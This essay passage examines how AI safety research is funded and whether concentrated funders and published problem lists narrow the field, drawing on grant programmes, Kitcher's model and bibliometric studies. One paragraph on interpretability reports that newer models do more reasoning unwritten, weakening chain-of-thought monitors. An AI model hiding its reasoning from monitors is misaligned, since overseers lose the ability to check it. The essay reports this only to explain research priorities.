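Three of the winning projects show how varied the portfolio is. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, studying, for example, what happens if designers deliberately make a system forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

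Grants in other fields do shift what scientists study, and this one clearly drew proposals from people outside the usual AI safety organizations. How much it changed anyone's research is less clear. Silverstein had already helped develop the training method, and the grant pays to test it at a larger scale and look for uses in alignment. This work may be what the field needs, or it might have gone ahead anyway under another name. One way to judge the grants' effect would be to follow the 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded. If most of them are still working on alignment in five years, the grants mattered less than they seem to.

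### Why OpenAI paid for ideas outside its own plans

OpenAI gave the fund £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the company's staff should concentrate on research that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It adds that outsiders have no disadvantage in many other kinds of work and can pursue conceptual or speculative ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap".

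OpenAI says that progress toward AGI might depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, and that today's dominant methods might stop working. If so, the most valuable research would be work whose success doesn't depend on those methods. This argument resembles Kitcher's.

A company can also benefit from being seen to support independent research. OpenAI says that its money has no influence on which projects the fund selects. That is a useful safeguard, but a fund that hopes for another donation has some reason not to annoy its donors. And $7.5 million is tiny compared with what the leading companies spend on building AI, so the grant is weak evidence of how strongly OpenAI believes its own argument.

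A single funding round may not be enough to build up a neglected approach. In February 2026, the science ministry, DSIT, promised a second round that summer in its announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An economist who had spent the spring learning about alignment to apply would have had to look elsewhere. Academics plan years ahead because they have doctoral students to support, so a problem list that is funded only once gives them a weak reason to change direction.

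### A close community of funders

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that a close-knit community has shaped the field's view of which problems matter. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, or from the study of threats to human survival. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the community sustains itself through its own web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. Members then take their ideas into jobs in companies, universities and government.

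Problem lists and grant money in AI safety are connected in several ways. Muehlhauser went on to make AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders. Open Philanthropy later published its own list in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million over five months for work in areas the organization had chosen with its technical advisers. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the organization, now called Coefficient Giving, also supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. The UK fund recommended Redwood's list of problems, among others, to applicants.

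The Alignment Project has overlaps of its own. Its advisory board includes Bengio and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Bengio's nonprofit received a grant, and OpenAI became a donor. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. Reviewers and a moderation board judged the proposals, and in a small field it would be hard to find expert advisers with no ties to any applicant. But when the same few people write lists, advise funders and apply for grants, agreement between the lists is weaker evidence that the lists name the right problems.

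Polanyi would have seen some of this overlap as healthy, since he thought science worked through scientists in neighboring fields judging one another's research. But the chain of neighbors he described ran across all of science, and no single group held most of the money. In AI safety, a researcher whom one or two funders consider mistaken may have nowhere else to apply.

Ahmed and colleagues are more convincing about how the community works than about the harm it has done. To show that its agenda was too narrow, someone would have to identify good projects that it turned down, which is hard. The field's early donors also paid for research that almost nobody else wanted. In 2012 Muehlhauser complained that nearly all the money for AGI went to capabilities, so a broader group of funders might have ignored safety.

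The Alignment Project is some evidence that the community has opened up, since many of its applicants came from mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Smaller funders also leave room for other ideas. The AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) calls the list of suggestions "non-exhaustive on purpose". Policy work may be narrower. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that a handful of advocacy groups in Washington think about tactics in the same way, and urges donors to build a portfolio before newly rich employees of AI companies begin to give.

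### Does urgency justify concentration?

Defenders of concentrated funding can reply that there may not be time for anything else. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, even a good idea is of little use if it needs fifteen years of work. A small group of like-minded funders can also act faster than a government. The Alignment Project, for example, took almost seven months from launch to first grants.

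Kitcher's model can show to what extent the first part of this reply holds. The earlier example had twenty researchers and two approaches, A with a 0.6 probability of being sound and B with a 0.3 probability, with diminishing returns on each. Now suppose that A is quick but B is slow, so that B helps only if dangerous AI arrives late enough.

| Chance that B has enough time | Best split (A / B) | Chance of success |
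|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 / 7 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 15 / 5 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 17 / 3 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 20 / 0 | 0.52 |

Urgency favors concentration, but it has to be severe to justify dropping B. If there is only a 50% chance that B will have enough time, three of the twenty should still work on it. All twenty should work on A only if that chance falls below about 30%. Safety researchers disagree about how soon dangerous AI will come, so many would accept the third row, and few funders could be sure of the last one. The case for concentrating would be stronger if the field were small or teams had a strict minimum size.

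The table also assumes that everyone knows which approach is more promising. OpenAI draws nearly the opposite conclusion from urgency, saying that the field needs "all hands on deck" because nobody knows which approaches will last. A funder can achieve both speed and variety by making many decisions quickly. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which began in 2026, offers founders of new safety organizations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build on it. The program publishes a list of suggestions, but it could support many different approaches if the people choosing the founders want it to.

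### Priorities that change within a year

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain its models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

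One of the team's reasons was that a complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were making good progress. Another was that the need had become more pressing. Companies often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that look inside a model could detect what the text leaves out. Anthropic already uses some of them in its monitors, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defense.

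Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well and suit the team's strengths. Each team's decision is reasonable, but if every company makes the same one, the field could end up like Kitcher's chemists, with nobody working on the slower approach.

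The slower approach may also be more promising than it seemed. In the fall of 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that neural networks mix many concepts in each neuron. Cammarata's preliminary audit of one large model suggested that about 90% of neurons' positive and negative responses have one main function. One OpenAI employee responded that alignment could now become a "normal science". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but thinks some of the excitement was excessive, partly because the 90% is not directly comparable with the much lower figure from earlier research. Anthropic's team had already been changing direction for a year, so its decision was not based on Cammarata's results. A funder who put "complete interpretability" at the top of a list in 2024, or crossed it off in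 early 2026, would have had reason to reconsider within months.

Funders' own circumstances change just as fast. Austin Chen wrote a set of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. When he published them on November 26 as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), he warned that some things had already changed, including Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The first question was how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would personally have guessed higher.

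Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who own parts of AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The gifts will go to many causes besides AI safety. If the share price fell by 80% before they gave anything, the pledge would be worth about $22 billion. Chen suspects that other big donors to AI safety are heavily exposed to AI as well. Several funders could therefore have to cut their grants at the same time, even if they had chosen different problems. One of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter much, because safety research would be less urgent if AI had stalled. But a company's shares can collapse while its rivals' models keep improving, and safety researchers would then lose their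 funding even though the danger had not fallen.

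## What studies of many fields show about funding and narrowing

Economists and sociologists have compared thousands of scientists and millions of papers to learn what usually happens when a funder names a topic or a few people dominate a field, since a single case can't show this. Much of this work concerns American biomedicine, because its main public funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), keeps detailed records of who applied for which grant.

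### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Scientists usually propose their own ideas to the NIH, but it also issues calls for research on narrow topics, such as childhood brain tumors, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each call. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics. Myers compared the wording of each call with that of scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied. If scientists apply to calls on unfamiliar topics only when more money is offered, the extra money suggests how much they require to switch.

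Scientists want a lot of funding in return for changing the direction of their research. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a 30% change in direction would take about $4 million in expected funding. In an earlier draft, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that even a small change required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

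A one-in-five chance of a $2 million grant is worth $400,000 in expected funding, a tenth of what Myers thinks a 30% change would take. Funding calls therefore attract mostly people who are already close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times as much effect on a scientist's decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

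Winning NIH funding temporarily changed what scientists worked on. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

The $4 million figure comes from a model of scientists' decisions to apply for grants, and Myers did not observe anyone accepting that sum to change subject. It is also an estimate for biomedical scientists, many of whom have laboratories to re-equip. A theorist could probably move for less, and a student choosing a first topic for even less. Targeted grants also attract more productive scientists, which Myers thinks may more than make up for the extra cost. They can broaden a field if the funder picks a neglected subject.

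These results cast some doubt on how far the UK's Alignment Project could redirect research. Its applicants had about a one-in-thirteen chance of a grant that averaged £450,000, so an application was worth roughly £35,000 on average. Even if economists and cryptographers would change topics for far less money than biologists would, most applicants probably already had work under way that fitted the project.

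### The penalty for moving

Scientists also have reason to fear that their work in a new area will be less successful. Ryan Hill and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents for a 2025 article in *Nature*. They measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the researcher had cited before. The further people moved, the less impact their new work tended to have. Hill and colleagues found this "pivot penalty", as they call it, in nearly every field and among scientists who switched to COVID-19 research during the pandemic.

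In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought Hill and colleagues had paid too little attention to the benefits of moving to a new field. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations for the results, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Citations may also understate newcomers' work, because people in the new field don't know them yet.

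A funder who wants to draw outsiders to a priority problem should therefore expect some disappointing early results. A two-year grant with a strict review at the end would tend to drop the people who had moved furthest from their earlier fields.

### When a star scientist dies

Outsiders may also avoid a field because one person dominates it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this by looking at what happened after such people died. They identified 452 eminent life scientists, or "stars", who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper from a star's last years, they defined a small subfield of articles with similar content. They compared these 3,076 subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

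After a star's death, their former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while other people published 8.6% more. The increase was largest for the most cited work, with non-collaborators publishing about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. Most of these authors were new to the subfield. They worked on its main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not build on the star's work.

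The stars don't seem to have excluded outsiders deliberately. Only three of the 452 had served on an NIH grant panel in their last five years, and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent.

One comparison comes close to testing whether agreement itself keeps people out. Azoulay and colleagues divided the subfields of the most eminent stars by how similar their articles were. After the star died, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 7% in the more uniform half, compared with 22% in the more varied half. Two other measures of how closely knit a subfield was showed differences in the same direction, but Azoulay and colleagues report that none of the differences was statistically significant. The comparison also can't separate agreement on a problem from agreement on an approach, because articles can be similar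 when their authors share a question, a method or both.

The newcomers' success is compatible with the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues studied the average performance of people who move, while Azoulay and colleagues counted papers by people who chose to enter when an opening appeared. A few movers can do very well even if most do worse than before.

It is less clear that science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also accept that a dominant figure might help a new field, because people who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's results. This possibility matters most for AGI research, but the study can't test it. The results also may not carry over to AI because they expect insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive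 equipment, and the largest AI models need it.

### Why the most cited papers stop changing

A field can also become hard to enter because it publishes so much. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most cited papers in one year with the next year's ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation was about 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

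Chu and Evans also looked at how often a paper is "disruptive", meaning that later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. About 49% of new papers were disruptive in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% were in subjects with 100,000.

They suggest two reasons. Readers who can't keep up judge new papers by their relation to famous ones, so authors present their work as extending something well known. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention, and none has time to build a following.

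But Chu and Evans can't rule out that cause and effect run partly the other way. A young field may try many ideas until one proves fruitful, and then grow because of it. Their finding that size mattered even after they allowed for the passage of time doesn't settle the question. AI after 2012 fits this explanation rather well, since AlexNet's success drew in many of the people who then cited it.

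Researchers in a field can also keep citing the same famous papers while studying a wide range of topics. New papers on speech and on proteins, for example, may both cite the original paper on transformers as standard background.

If Chu and Evans are right about overloaded readers, a list of priority problems might help an unknown researcher, because readers could look for any new paper on a listed problem instead of starting from famous papers. The list might equally become another thing everyone has to cite. Their data can't show which would happen, because they compared fields by size, not by whether they had a list.

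### How diverse is AI research?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the range of topics directly. They collected AI papers posted on arXiv, a preprint website, up to August 2020. A program sorted the words in the abstracts into more than 550 topics, such as medical imaging, online advertising and automated proof.

A field is more diverse if it has more topics, if it divides its papers more evenly between them, and if the topics differ more from one another. One of the measures that Klinger and colleagues used, the Rao-Stirling index, takes account of the last two:

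*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ.

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the field's work on topic *i*, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, and the sum covers every pair of different topics in both orders. The distance is large when the two topics rarely appear in the same paper. In effect, the index is the average distance between two papers picked at random.

Suppose two fields each publish 100 papers a year on images, language and logic. Images and language are close, 0.2 apart, and logic is 0.8 from both.

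| Field | Images | Language | Logic | Rao-Stirling index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.18 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.38 |

The fields have the same output and the same topics, but B is about twice as diverse. If B's logicians all switched to language, its index would fall to about 0.10, lower than A's, even though its papers would be fairly evenly split between the two remaining topics. Klinger and colleagues also used an index that depends only on the distances, not on how many papers each topic has. A and B would score the same on that index.

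The Rao-Stirling index for AI rose strongly after 2012 and leveled off from 2017, so "stagnation" describes the trend better than the "narrowing" in the title of Klinger and colleagues' paper. They got broadly similar results when they changed how they selected papers and sorted topics, though some versions showed a decline.

The index's rise after 2012 is surprising, because Koch and Peterson found that neural networks were taking over in the same years. Both findings can be right, because the index counts both problems and methods as topics, and researchers were applying neural networks to many more problems, including privacy, health and robotics. Kitcher's argument for dividing a field concerns approaches to a single problem, so the index can't show whether AI had the kind of variety he wanted.

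### What companies contributed

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with and without company authors. In equal samples from after 2015, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems and computing hardware, while universities did more on health, law and ethics.

The evidence is weaker for individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues examined 188 of them from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how much each published. All twelve of their main estimates suggest that companies were narrower. They mark all twelve as at least weakly significant, but by their own test statistics only three pass the usual 5% threshold. Some famous universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organizations, as were Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide.

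Company papers received about twice as many citations as other papers, and 60% had a university co-author. Klinger and colleagues suspect that companies influence academic research through these citations and collaborations, but they did not test whether researchers changed topics after working with a company. Popular subjects could also attract both companies and citations.

They recommend that public funders invest patiently in second-best methods, but acknowledge that funders are also tempted to back whatever currently works best and that their budgets are small compared with those of the companies. They add that applicants know more than funders about whether an unusual idea is good, and that some will exaggerate to get the money.

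The data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they cover an earlier period of AI. Repeating the analysis today would be harder in one respect, because it can count only published research and companies now keep some of their most advanced work private.

### Would a narrower field solve its problems sooner?

These studies count applications, papers, citations and topics. None of them records when a field solved its main problems, so they can't show whether a less diverse field solved them sooner or later. Less diversity can even be a sign of success. When chemists gave up phlogiston, they stopped writing papers based on it, and chemistry improved. Klinger and colleagues similarly concede that some of the variety in AI research may exist only because academics lack the skills or equipment to use the best methods.

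To answer the question, researchers would have to find many fields with comparable problems, measure how widely each field spread its effort beforehand, and record when each problem was solved. AGI research would be hard to include because people disagree about what would count as a solution.

The studies also don't show what a published list of problems does without funding. Each NIH call in Myers's data combined a topic with a budget, Chu and Evans studied field size, and Azoulay and colleagues studied dominant researchers. The historical evidence on lists alone is mixed. Hilbert's problems occupied mathematicians for a century without any grants attached, but British universities ignored the Royal Society's letter. Mathematicians may have found it easier to change direction because they had no laboratories to rebuild.

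A funder could test fairly cheaply whether publishing a list of priority problems narrows a field even without funding. It could write twenty problem statements of similar quality, publish ten chosen at random with no money attached, and count the papers on all twenty over the next five years. If the published ten gained papers and the field's diversity index fell, the list would be the likely cause. However, the funder would have to withhold ten good problems for five years.
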